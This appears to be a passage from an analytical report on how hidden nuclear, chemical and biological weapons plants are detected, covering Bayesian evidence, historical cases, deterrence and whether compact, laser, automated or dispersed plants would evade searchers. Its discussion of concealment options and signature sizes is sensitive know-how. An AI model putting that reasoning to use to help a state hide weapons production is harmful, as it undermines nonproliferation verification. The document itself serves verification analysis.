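The chance that a flagged building is the plant depends heavily on the base rate, the share of candidates that are real plants, which here is only 1 in 10,000. Many people would guess 90 percent, but that is the chance that the method flags the plant.

To add more evidence, it helps to work with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears at real plants divided by how often it appears at harmless buildings. Then:

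New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The first method has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. It turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into 90 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 0.9 percent. If a second, independent indicator appears at 50 percent of real plants and 1 percent of harmless buildings, its ratio is 50. A building with both indicators has odds of 4,500 to 9,999, or a 31 percent chance of being the plant. A third independent indicator as strong as the second would raise that to 96 percent.

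Only 45 percent of real plants would show both indicators (0.9 × 0.5), so requiring both would miss more than half of them. Analysts therefore do better to use the second indicator to decide which leads to check first than to rule out every building that lacks it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares this kind of search to pooled testing for a disease, in which a cheap, error-prone test identifies the people who need an expensive, reliable one. Here, the initial screening would reduce the number of buildings inspectors have to swipe from 10,000 to about 100.

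A good tip can help more than a better sensor. If an informant correctly narrows the search to 20 buildings, each has a 5 percent chance of being the facility, and the same first indicator raises that to 83 percent for a building it flags. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable in the IAEA's search for undeclared plants.

### Evidence that shares a source

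Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only if the indicators are independent. Suppose the indicators are unusual cooling equipment and a heavy power supply, both of which a cold-storage warehouse also has. If 40 percent of the harmless buildings with the cooling equipment also have the power supply, the power supply's likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 1.25 (0.5 / 0.4), and the chance that the building is the plant falls from 31 percent to about 1.1 percent.

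The same thing happens when two reports come from one person. If the second merely repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the chance stays at 0.9 percent. Often the analyst can't tell. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the second report is a copy, whether or not the first is true. Its likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 2.9

The chance that the building is the plant is then only about 2.5 percent. A modest doubt about where a report came from can therefore remove most of its value. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the official American inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, found this problem in the president's daily briefings, where frequent reports on a topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all had the same source.

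Different kinds of detail about one purchase can be more useful than repeated reports of it. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building at Al-Kibar. The purchase alone is weak evidence, since hospitals need shielding. The conflicting paperwork and the timing of the cancellation are independent pieces of evidence, and both are much harder to reconcile with Syria's explanation.

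### What silence proves

A search that finds nothing should lower suspicion, but by how much depends on its detection probability. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden plant, and a year's search finds no sign of one. If the search had a 70 percent chance of finding a real plant, the remaining suspicion is:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3 percent

If the search had only a 15 percent chance of detecting undeclared activity, finding nothing leaves the suspicion at about 9 percent, almost where it started. Both searches might lead to the same published statement that inspectors saw no sign of such activity.

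Each further year without a detection lowers suspicion if it brings an independent chance of detection. If that chance is 15 percent a year, it takes between seven and eight years to lower suspicion as much as one year at 70 percent. But a search that missed a plant last year because it is inside a mountain will probably miss it again this year. If half of all hidden plants were undetectable by the method, suspicion would not fall below about 5 percent however long the search went on.

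Analysts seldom know which of these situations they are in. Listner told an IAEA conference that specialists had long considered it impossible to estimate the probability of detecting undeclared facilities. This uncertainty also matters for later inspections. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA definition that allows slower detection in a state where the agency has concluded that nothing undeclared exists. Inspecting less where suspicion is low is sensible, but if the original search missed a plant, inspectors could end up looking less hard in the country that has it.

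A negative finding is much stronger when inspectors can calculate how much material should exist than when they have only searched for hidden buildings and found none, because the calculation limits how much is likely to be missing. After South Africa gave up its weapons, the IAEA used the enrichment plant's operating records to recalculate its daily output. According to the National Academies, the result matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kg, or about 5 percent. This limited what was likely to be missing to about one bomb's worth, although it could not prove that the declaration was complete.

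### How seven programmes came to light

The table gives a rough idea of how detection has worked in past cases. It lists the first evidence that clearly established what each state was doing, which usually came well after the first suspicions. The starting dates are approximate, and most of the nuclear dates come from *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (Hansen, 2011), a review by a former American intelligence official.

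| Programme | First decisive evidence | Who had it | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | Dust samples and inspections after the Gulf War | IAEA and UN inspectors | About 10 (1981–1991) |
| North Korea, plutonium | Isotopes in swipe samples | IAEA | About 14 (late 1970s–1992) |
| Iran, centrifuges | An agent in A. Q. Khan's supply network | CIA | About 15 (mid-1980s–2000) |
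| Syria, reactor | Photographs from inside the building | Israel | About 6 (2001–2007) |
| Libya, centrifuges | Agents in Khan's network and a seized cargo | CIA and British intelligence | About 8 (1995–2003) |
| South Africa, nuclear weapons | Satellite photographs of a test site | Soviet Union | About 7 (1970–1977) |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | A senior scientist's defection | Britain | At least 14 (1975–1989) |

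The median delay is about ten years, but as far as is publicly known, none of the six nuclear programmes had a finished weapon when the decisive evidence appeared. The Soviet biological programme had no comparable bottleneck and was already enormous when Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

The decisive evidence came from people in three of the seven cases, from samples taken after inspectors had gained access in two, and from photographs taken inside the building in one. Satellites provided it only in South Africa, where they photographed a test site, so overhead pictures of a production plant were not decisive in any case. Satellites were still valuable for finding leads. American intelligence, for example, watched the construction of North Korea's reactor in the 1980s and of Natanz in 2001.

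The delays depend on what counts as the beginning and the end. Libya's delay is eight years if measured from its approach to Khan, but about 16 by an American commission's count. The National Academies' history lists South Africa as a success because the test site confirmed existing suspicions. Hansen counts it as a surprise because American intelligence did not know that South Africa had then built an arsenal. The South African government did not reveal until 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs.

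The table omits programmes that nobody has discovered, which affects the delays as well as the number of cases. A programme that began in 2010 and will come to light in 2040 is missing, so the true average delay is probably longer than the average in the table. The gap is likely to be smaller for successful nuclear programmes, because a nuclear test is hard to hide, and changes of government have opened some old programmes to scrutiny. A small biological programme that its owners quietly closed could stay unknown indefinitely.

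The table is also a poor guide to how well the Additional Protocol works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* found no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while the protocol applied there. The protocol may have deterred some states, the states that accepted it may have had no such plans, or a plant may have gone undetected. The record so far doesn't show which explanation is right.

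### How analysts go wrong

Famous intelligence failures are also an unrepresentative sample, because official inquiries investigate mistakes and rarely study correct estimates. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, compared Cold War estimates by American, British and German intelligence services. He reported in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong about half the time. He also reported that, since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates.

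Even an accuracy score above 90 percent is a poor measure of how often an intelligence service would notice a secret programme. If only one country in 20 had one, an analyst who always answered "no programme" would be right 95 percent of the time but would miss every secret programme.

Analysts can make either kind of error by fitting new evidence to the answer they expect. In 1974 American intelligence judged that South Africa was unlikely to pursue nuclear weapons, although by Hansen's account the country's prime minister had authorised a bomb four years earlier. Also in 1974, analysts explained the drilling at India's test site as a search for water or perhaps oil, and India's first nuclear test surprised them.

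American agencies made both errors in turn with Iraq. In November 1990 they thought Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Iraq was in fact much closer, and the agencies' fear of repeating the mistake influenced later estimates. By 1997, according to the WMD Commission, analysts had "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted its programme, but said they could not be sure that it hadn't. Their suspicion was reasonable at first, but it hardened until they were in effect demanding proof that Iraq had no banned weapons.

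Analysts also treated missing or contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said, correctly, that its aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. If they would have counted both a confession and a denial as support for the centrifuge theory, Iraq's answer was not a test of it.

An empty building is at least as likely if there is no weapons programme as if there is a well-hidden one. Finding a building empty should therefore lower suspicion of a programme, or leave it unchanged if concealment is perfect.

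Direct signs of concealment, such as scraped soil or a false façade, can be evidence of a violation, but their strength depends on how often innocent governments also hide things. If 90 percent of violators and 30 percent of comparable innocent states would behave this way, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a 10 percent probability of violation rises to 25 percent. Iraq had reasons for secrecy even without a weapons programme. It was evading sanctions to buy rocket parts, and Hansen suggests that Saddam Hussein wanted his neighbours to believe he still had banned weapons.

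UN inspectors tested the American estimates fairly well before the 2003 invasion. Hansen reports that they carried out about 700 inspections at some 500 sites, including about three dozen that American intelligence had suggested, and found nothing significant. If each of 36 tips had a 10 percent chance of leading to a find, independent of the others, all 36 would fail only about 2 percent of the time. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, said his team had begun to have doubts by January 2003.

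George Tenet, then head of the CIA, later said that a source had described an elaborate Iraqi plan to deceive the inspectors. Such a plan might have defeated many of the visits at once, which would make the empty sites weaker evidence that Iraq had no weapons. But the empty sites were still no reason to be more confident that the weapons existed.

It is harder to establish whether political pressure distorted the estimates. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had, and said that every analyst it asked denied changing a judgement under pressure. The Carnegie Endowment objected that the commission's own report described two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. Hansen argues that officials did not dictate the conclusions but applied enough pressure to discourage a thorough review of the evidence.

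Hansen's view seems the most plausible. Asking analysts whether they gave in to pressure is a weak test, because some may not have noticed it and others may not want to admit it. An agency that removes its doubters can also end up with a one-sided estimate even if no politician orders one.

### How much risk is enough to deter

A state may decide against building a secret plant even if it would probably get away with it. Suppose its leaders value success at B and expect to lose C if others catch them in time. On this simple view, they should hold back if the chance of getting caught is greater than:

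B / (B + C)

If leaders expect to lose as much from being caught as they would gain from success, deterring them requires a chance of detection above 50 percent. If the expected loss is four times the gain, a 20 percent chance is enough, and if it is a quarter of the gain, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. Detection will not deter leaders who expect no penalty, however likely it is.

These leaders care about the chance that outsiders will both find the plant and do something about it. If they expect a 60 percent chance of detection but think that other governments would act only half the time, the effective risk is 30 percent. History gives them some reason to doubt that governments would act. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, reviewed eight cases and found that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason for inaction.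 The United States quickly pressed South Korea to abandon its weapons project in the 1970s, but other priorities made it reluctant to act against Pakistan, whose progress it also understood well.

Detection has to come early enough for a response to work. Suppose a secret programme needs five years to produce a bomb and outsiders have a 15 percent chance of finding it each year. Their chance of finding it before it succeeds is 56 percent. If sanctions or negotiations would take two years to stop it, outsiders must find it within the first three years, and the chance falls to 39 percent. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* points out that early warning also leaves governments with more options.

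The IAEA's timeliness goals are narrower because they apply to declared material. According to Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, the agency appeared to meet these goals in four prominent cases while the states were carrying out illegal nuclear work, but it detected violations in only one.

Uncertainty can still work in the inspectors' favour, because a cheating state doesn't know what they will find. The National Academies give the example of a state with 100 tons of fissile material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons. If the state hid 2 tons, it would have only an even chance of escaping notice, because the inspectors' estimate could be too high as well as too low. To have a 94 percent chance, it could hide only 0.4 tons. Because the stockpile is so large, even that small fraction would be enough for dozens of bombs.

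False accusations weaken deterrence, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons and ended its nuclear programme by 2003, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Investigating a lead properly before acting on it therefore protects innocent states and preserves the incentive to comply.

States that face a high risk of detection may also choose hedging over hiding a weapons programme. Allison and Herzog make this distinction, drawing on work by the political scientist Vipin Narang. Hedging means building up nuclear capabilities legally while putting off the decision to make a bomb, so there is no secret plant to find. If a hedging state later races for a bomb, inspectors may notice almost at once, but other governments could have only weeks to respond.

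## Whether small or automated plants would escape detection

Hedging appeals to a state that expects others to find a hidden plant. If new technology made plants much harder to find, hiding one would look more attractive. Production equipment is becoming smaller, more efficient and more automated, and each change weakens some of the signatures that searchers use. How much a signature weakens depends on whether it comes from the equipment or the product.

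### What a perfectly compact plant would still need

A signature is reducible if better engineering can shrink it. Floor area, staff, imports and most of the power demand are reducible, because they depend on how good the machines are. An irreducible signature comes with the product itself. No machine can extract more uranium-235 than its feed contains, for example. Even a plant that captured every atom of it would need this much natural uranium for one significant quantity:

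25 kg / 0.00711 ≈ 3,500 kg

A real plant leaves some uranium-235 in the waste, so it needs about seven tonnes of uranium. Nearly all of that comes out as depleted uranium, which the state has to store or dump. Using less uranium requires more separative work.

No physical law requires a future enrichment plant to draw a noticeable amount of electricity. The thermodynamic minimum for separating the isotopes in one significant quantity is less than one kilowatt-hour, while an efficient centrifuge plant uses about 250,000 kilowatt-hours. However, nobody knows how to build a plant that comes close to the minimum.

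| Signature | Amount for one significant quantity a year | Can engineering shrink it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment floor area | About 500 square metres with P-2 centrifuges | Yes |
| Enrichment power | About 28 kilowatts with efficient centrifuges | Yes |
| Staff and imports | Varies widely | Yes |
| Natural uranium | About 7 tonnes | Not below 3.5 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium waste | Almost as much as the feed | Only by using less feed |
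| Reactor heat, for plutonium | About 30 megawatts | Very little |
| Krypton-85, for plutonium | About 110 TBq | The state can trap it at great cost but can't avoid making it |

The plutonium route has a much larger minimum signature. Making plutonium in a reactor requires splitting a number of atoms roughly proportional to the amount of plutonium made, which produces heat and krypton-85. Over a year, the reactor gives off about a thousand times as much energy as the efficient centrifuge plant consumes, a difference that better equipment won't eliminate.

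A signature that a state cannot eliminate can still be hard to detect. Seven tonnes of uranium makes about ten tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which a single truck could carry. The state needs far less uranium if it starts with enriched material. About 500 kg of uranium at 5 percent, or 42 kg at 60 percent, contains one significant quantity of uranium-235. As plants shrink, tracking uranium therefore becomes more important relative to looking for buildings.

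### Centrifuges have already done most of the shrinking

The compact enrichment plants that people worry about often already exist. Gaseous diffusion needs about 2,400 kWh per SWU, and efficient centrifuges need about 50. A process that needed only 10 kWh would save another 40 kWh, less than 2 percent of what the move to centrifuges saved. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* similarly predicts only a modest energy improvement from lasers by comparison.

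Centrifuges have also improved greatly since Pakistan's P-2. Habib lists the P-2 at 5 SWU a year, a machine from the European company Urenco at 40, and an American design with a 12-metre rotor at 300. On capacity alone, 5,000 SWU a year would take 1,000 P-2s, 125 of the Urenco machines or 17 of the American ones. A working cascade needs a suitable arrangement of stages, so 17 machines might not be enough, and no state is known to have built a secret plant with anything so advanced. But a secret plant doesn't need the best machines, because even the 1,000 P-2s would fit in an ordinary warehouse and draw 200 kilowatts. Habib argued in 2007 that searchers would need other information to learn roughly where such a plant was.

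If satellites already can't identify a plant, halving its size makes little difference to a satellite search. The smaller size could affect detection more if it also changed what the state had to buy, how many people it had to employ, or how much uranium it had to process.

### 3D-printed parts

Allison and Herzog argue that states could 3D-print centrifuge parts, including steel rotors, and so avoid both export controls and conspicuous factories. If they are right, analysts would lose some of their best procurement evidence, such as orders for special steel tubes.

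There is little evidence that printed rotors would work in an enrichment plant. Allison and Herzog cite earlier work on the possibility but do not report a test of a printed rotor in a working centrifuge. A rotor must spin extremely fast for years, and a plant needs hundreds or thousands that behave alike. A printed part that looks right may not meet these requirements. By late 2026, no country was publicly known to have run an enrichment plant on printed rotors.

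Even if printing worked well, it might matter less than it seems. A state satisfied with the simple centrifuges that Kemp describes can already get around export controls. A state that wants better ones could avoid some purchases by printing parts, but it would have to buy industrial printers, suitable metal powder and equipment for testing the parts. These have many civilian uses, so orders for them would be weaker evidence than an order for rotor tubes, but they would still leave records.

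Printing does nothing to reduce the uranium the plant needs, the waste it produces or the enriched particles that settle on its walls.

### Laser enrichment

Laser enrichment separates uranium isotopes with finely tuned light instead of by spinning them. Australian scientists developed the most advanced process, SILEX, in the 1990s, and the American company Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) is trying to commercialise it. According to NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, a plant able to make a bomb's worth of uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court, whereas commercial centrifuge plants often exceed tens of thousands of square metres.

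That comparison exaggerates the change, because it sets a laser plant for one bomb against centrifuge plants that fuel many power stations. The laser figure comes from *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016), which modelled a plant whose builders lack access to the secret SILEX design. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) gives the plant's dimensions as 15 by 20 metres, or 300 square metres, and its output as 32.5 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Scaling up Habib's P-2 plant to the same output gives about 650 square metres. The laser plant would need less than half the space, but both would be small buildings, one smaller than a basketball court (about 420 square metres) and the other about one and a half times that size.

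*Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium* (Snyder, 2021) puts the work at 9,000 SWU a year and the laser plant's electricity use at less than 10 kWh per SWU, compared with 50 for Urenco's centrifuges. The laser plant would therefore average about 10 kilowatts or less, and efficient centrifuges doing the same work about 51. Neither load would stand out on a power grid. However, the size and energy estimates rest on different assumptions about the equipment's dimensions, so one plant might not be both that small and that efficient.

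Better estimates would require design information that the developers keep secret. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Proliferation assessment of third generation laser uranium enrichment technology* (2016) called for a formal public assessment based on the real design. About a decade later, CSIS's *SILEX* was still calling for one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not provide one when it reviewed GLE's planned plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Its *GLE Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility, McCracken County, Kentucky Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) lists nonproliferation and IAEA safeguards among the issues outside its scope.

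According to the NRC's environmental statement, the plant would handle its feed, product and waste much as other enrichment plants do, apart from the laser step. It would occupy a 130-hectare site with two electrical substations, cooling towers and up to 350 employees. Each year trucks would make about 900 deliveries of uranium hexafluoride and take away about 800 loads of depleted waste. In GLE's earlier design for a plant in North Carolina, the yard for waste cylinders alone covered 465,000 square feet, according to Power Magazine's *SILEX Process Promises Third-Generation Uranium Enrichment Technology for U.S* (2013). That is more than 140 times the area of Snyder's model plant.

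A secret laser plant would be hundreds of times smaller than the one at Paducah, so it would need very few truckloads. But it would still need uranium hexafluoride, so the state would need either a conversion plant or a diverted supply. Sampling the air near the plant would probably help no more than it does with centrifuges, because the North Carolina design also kept most of its gas below atmospheric pressure. Swipes taken inside would be more useful, because inspectors could use the share of uranium-234 in the dust to help determine whether the state had used lasers or centrifuges.

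The larger effect may be on procurement. CSIS points out that a laser programme would replace tightly controlled rotor materials with lasers and optics that hospitals, factories and universities also buy, so analysts would have more innocent orders to sort through. Sources disagree about how many states could use the equipment. Power Magazine quotes the Australian government's view that only a few countries have the industrial skills to make SILEX equipment. Snyder thinks laser expertise has spread widely enough to make the method more accessible, but suspects that mastering higher levels of enrichment is among the hardest parts.

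States have tried laser enrichment in secret before. The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* notes that the IAEA has reported on such work in Iran, Iraq and South Korea. None of the three is known to have used lasers to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. That record supports the sceptics, though all three programmes used older equipment.

Commercial laser enrichment has also moved slowly. GLE received a licence for the North Carolina plant in 2012, but low uranium prices stalled the project. The company completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025, and the NRC has licensed the Paducah plant for up to 6 million SWU a year, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). GLE has not yet made a final investment decision, but it hopes to start operating by 2030 and reach full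 capacity in 2036. R&D World's *A new method of uranium enrichment* reports that a second American company, LIS Technologies, plans a pilot plant by December 2029 and full production by the end of 2032.

Snyder warns against judging the risk of weapons production by whether GLE succeeds commercially. A company has to compete with centrifuges on price, while a government seeking a bomb may tolerate an expensive and unreliable plant. If GLE succeeds, it could also train people and develop suppliers whose knowledge then spreads. This matters more to someone searching for hidden plants than the few hundred square metres that lasers might save.

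### Small chemical reactors and automated laboratories

Continuous-flow reactors make chemicals in a steady stream instead of in large batches, so the equipment can be much smaller. Drug manufacturers already use them. A chemical weapons plant that used them might not need the large process building and oversized ventilation that helped analysts identify Rabta.

A compact plant that matched Rabta's estimated output of 30 tonnes of mustard gas would still need at least 30 tonnes of ingredients, and normally more because chemical reactions produce waste. Its operators would also have to store the dangerous product and load it into weapons. Purchases, waste and munitions would therefore matter more to inspectors than the building.

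This protection is weaker for small quantities. A state or group that wanted only kilograms could buy too little to attract attention, but it could also do that with ordinary laboratory equipment. Compact reactors matter most for a programme too large for a laboratory but small enough to avoid suspicious bulk orders. It is unclear how many real programmes would fall in that range. As far as is publicly known, nobody has measured how often inspectors would miss a plant that uses compact reactors. Finding such reactors in a drug factory is very weak evidence of weapons work.

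Biological production has almost no comparable minimum size, because a small culture can multiply. Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium exposed a programme that aimed at a large stockpile, but a programme with a smaller aim could buy far less. Project Bacchus showed that a small team could build a working plant from commercial equipment, even without newer technology.

Automated laboratories, in which robots handle samples and run experiments, would change staffing more than size. Robots take up space and need maintenance, so an automated laboratory may be larger than a manual one with the same output. The organism's genetic sequence would remain the most specific evidence, and collecting it would still require access to the building.

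### Fewer workers and more machines

Automation could weaken human intelligence, which has often mattered more than any sensor. Suppose each person in a secret programme has a 0.02 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independent of everyone else. Over ten years, a programme with 1,000 people has this chance of exposure:

1 − 0.9998^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 86 percent

With 100 people, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The 0.02 percent figure is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a government that fears defectors would want a smaller staff.

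The real effect would probably be smaller, because people in a programme don't all know the same things. Robots would mainly replace operators and technicians, some of whom have been important witnesses, such as Mordechai Vanunu at Dimona. But Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological programme, was a senior scientist, and an automated programme would still need people who understood its purpose. The agents who exposed Iran's and Libya's centrifuge work were in A. Q. Khan's supply network, so automating the plants would not have removed them.

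An automated plant could need more suppliers. Robots, sensors and control equipment carry serial numbers and need spare parts, and some need specialist repairs. A supplier might notice that a supposed food factory had ordered equipment it couldn't use. Many of these products are common, so one order would seldom be suspicious, but each extra supplier is another organisation that could keep a record or employ an informant.

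Control software also creates risks for a plant's owner. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz by interfering with their control system. An intelligence service that can enter a control system might instead copy its records, which could reveal what the plant makes and how much. The owner can isolate the system from outside networks, though Natanz's isolation did not stop Stuxnet.

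AI might replace some of the experts too. Allison and Herzog expect language models to supply knowledge that a state once had to recruit or import. That could remove contacts that might reveal a program, such as a foreign consultant's visits. If the state used a commercial AI service, the company might have records of its questions, but it would have none if the state ran a model on its own computers. The state would still need people with at least some expertise to check the answers before it could trust them.

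Automation removes some potential informants but adds purchases and software that outsiders can trace. Which effect is larger depends on the programme. A large plant that replaced hundreds of operators could become considerably safer from leaks, whereas a small one with a trusted staff of 20 would gain much less and might attract more attention by buying robots.

### A race between concealment and detection

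Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of what could happen if technology helped concealment faster than detection. It gives each side an index. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, to reflect the view that searchers now have the advantage. Concealment then grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120:

Concealment after t years = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, depends on the scenario. Detection improves in steps because governments tend to adopt new methods after crises. In the standard case, it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these gains to the arrival of swipe sampling and routine high-resolution satellite images. Their alternative "moonshot" scenario adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the indices.

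The gap determines the chance that searchers detect a secret programme. In the standard case:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

In this model, the gap is concealment minus detection. The chance of detection ranges from almost certain when searchers are far ahead to 10 percent when concealment is far ahead. The model also assumes that states start secret weapons programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years.

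| AI scenario | Initial doubling time for concealment | Concealment overtakes detection | Undetected programmes expected in ten years | With the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3 years | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. After that, each year adds about 0.045 undetected programmes (0.05 × 0.9). In the transformative scenario, concealment is ahead for 8.9 of the ten years, which gives about 0.40 undetected programmes.

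Allison and Herzog then assume that states start new programmes more often as concealment gets well ahead of detection, at up to four times the original rate. With this assumption, the transformative result rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which implies a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years. The moonshot lowers the result to 0.90. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain moderate growth in concealment, but that very fast growth would also require controls on the technology and efforts to reduce states' desire for weapons.

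### Testing the model

Allison and Herzog say that their index is a way to structure the problem, not a prediction. This caution is necessary because nobody has measured the index values, and a point of detection does not correspond to a particular number of satellites or inspectors. The growth rates come from other fields, including computer chips and AI benchmarks. The slowest rate is meant to match the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images, even though satellite images mainly help detection.

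The starting values also imply far better detection than history supports. With searchers 30 points ahead, the formula gives them only about a 1 in 180,000 chance of missing a programme, yet Iraq, Libya and Iran each kept programmes hidden for years. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope to match a detection probability of about 90 percent, but their formula gives 90 percent at a lead of only about 5 points. A smaller initial lead would bring the crossover closer.

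The simulation caps concealment at 120 and detection at 59 in the standard case and 82 with the moonshot, so concealment must eventually overtake detection in every scenario. The moonshot seems to eliminate the danger in the limited scenario mainly because the simulation stops after ten years, about four months before concealment would take the lead. Allison and Herzog describe the cap of 120 as a stand-in for physical limits such as material throughput, but it doesn't represent any actual quantity of uranium, heat or waste.

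In the transformative scenario, the chance of detection drops from about 90 percent to about 20 percent in roughly four months. A sudden improvement in AI could help a state design a plant or plan its purchases, but it could not move an existing reactor, remove uranium particles that had already settled on nearby roofs or stop former employees from remembering what they had seen. Programmes also take years to build, so the chance of detection would probably fall more gradually, as new plants replaced the kind that searchers know how to find.

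Even the attempt rate is uncertain. Allison and Herzog support it partly by counting secret programmes that came to light after 1991, which leaves out any that stayed secret. They also state that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the expected number of undetected programmes in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

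The model is still useful for showing what the disagreement depends on. If concealment improves continuously but detection improves only after crises, delay becomes harmful, and an early improvement in detection can help more than a larger one made later. Whether this applies to weapons production depends on how quickly states can turn new tools into working plants.

### How quickly states absorb new tools

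Allison and Herzog summarise Montgomery's (2025) argument that states may struggle to build small or automated plants. New technology has often been too complex for weak institutions, and much of the necessary skill comes from practice and is hard for outsiders to pass on. Libya, for example, bought designs and parts for thousands of centrifuges but never built a working enrichment plant.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from a crate of centrifuge parts because ordinary people and companies already use it. A state may therefore have experienced users before it starts a weapons programme. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts formed the core of the army's drone operations. AI can explain a task as well as perform part of it, so it might supply some of the skill that Libya lacked.

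AI progress since 2025 has strengthened one part of their case. By December 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results refute both the objection that language models cannot produce new scientific results and the limited scenario's assumption that models level off at about the standard of capable graduate students.

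AI's achievements in mathematics and programming are limited evidence that it could help conceal a weapons plant. A proof or a program can be checked on a computer, often within hours. A centrifuge plant needs suitable materials, uranium hexafluoride and machines that keep running for months, and its builders discover many faults only by testing it. AI could shorten the design work and help diagnose problems, but the builders would still have to obtain the parts and run the tests. If AI halved the two years of design work in a five-year project, the project would take four years. Searchers would have less time to find the plant, but it would need as much uranium as before.

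North Korea's new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, a large centrifuge building inside a complex that analysts watch closely, is one sign that production has changed little so far. It is weak evidence about what a more secretive state would do, because North Korea has no great need to hide another plant. Still, no public case from 2026 involves a state using AI to build or conceal a weapons plant.

Montgomery's argument therefore seems the better guide to physical production over the next few years, although Allison and Herzog are right that expertise is becoming easier to obtain. AI is most likely to benefit states that already have capable engineers, factories and a supply of uranium, and would remove fewer obstacles for a country that lacked all three.

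Inspectors are also slow to adopt new methods. Software can already help analysts read trade records and satellite images, but inspectors need money, legal authority and confidence in the results before they can rely on a new method. For example, the Additional Protocol has included wide-area sampling since 1997, but as far as is publicly known, the IAEA's board has still not approved it.

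## Whether spreading production over many sites would hide it

A state that can build small plants could split its production among many of them. Each would be harder to find than one large plant, but searchers would have more chances to find one. Whether splitting production helps the state hide it depends on how much the risk of detection at each site falls as the site shrinks.

### The arithmetic of many sites

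Suppose a state uses N sites and searchers have the same independent chance, p, of finding each one. Their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The comparison is with a single large plant that searchers have a 40 percent chance of finding. The table shows what happens if the state divides the same production among ten or fifty sites.

| Risk at each site | Ten sites | Fifty sites |
|---|---|---|
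| Falls in proportion to size | 4% each, 34% overall | 0.8% each, 33% overall |
| Drops to 0.5% because small sites blend into the background | 5% overall | 22% overall |
| Stays at 5% because of purchases, transport and people | 40% overall | 92% overall |

To do better than a single plant, a state with fifty sites would have to keep the risk of detection at each below about 1 percent. If every site carries a fixed 5 percent risk, ten sites are no safer than the single plant and fifty are much worse. If the risk falls in proportion to a site's size, the state gains little and has to run many more plants. It gains a great deal if small sites blend into the background, though even a 0.5 percent risk at each site adds up over fifty.

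### What determines the risk at each site

Splitting up production doesn't reduce the total uranium needed or krypton-85 released, but it can make each release harder to detect. By Schoeppner's estimates, if twelve plants each took a year to separate 8 kg of plutonium, air samples might reveal the programme over a combined area of less than 12,000 square kilometres, compared with about 23,000 for one plant with the same total output.

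Splitting a large plant into smaller ones helps it blend into the background only if the large plant would have stood out. A hall of 1,000 centrifuges already looks like an ordinary building in satellite images, so dividing it into ten smaller halls would make it almost no harder to find that way. Replacing a 30-megawatt reactor with ten smaller ones would make the heat from each harder to detect, but the state would then have to build, fuel and staff ten reactors.

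Spreading production over many sites does much less to reduce the risk of detection through people and purchases. Even a small site needs a building, deliveries and someone who knows what it is for. Nuclear sites also have to exchange material, and every trip is another opportunity for detection. Ten small enrichment plants, for example, would each need a supply of uranium hexafluoride, and the state would have to bring their product together to make a weapon.

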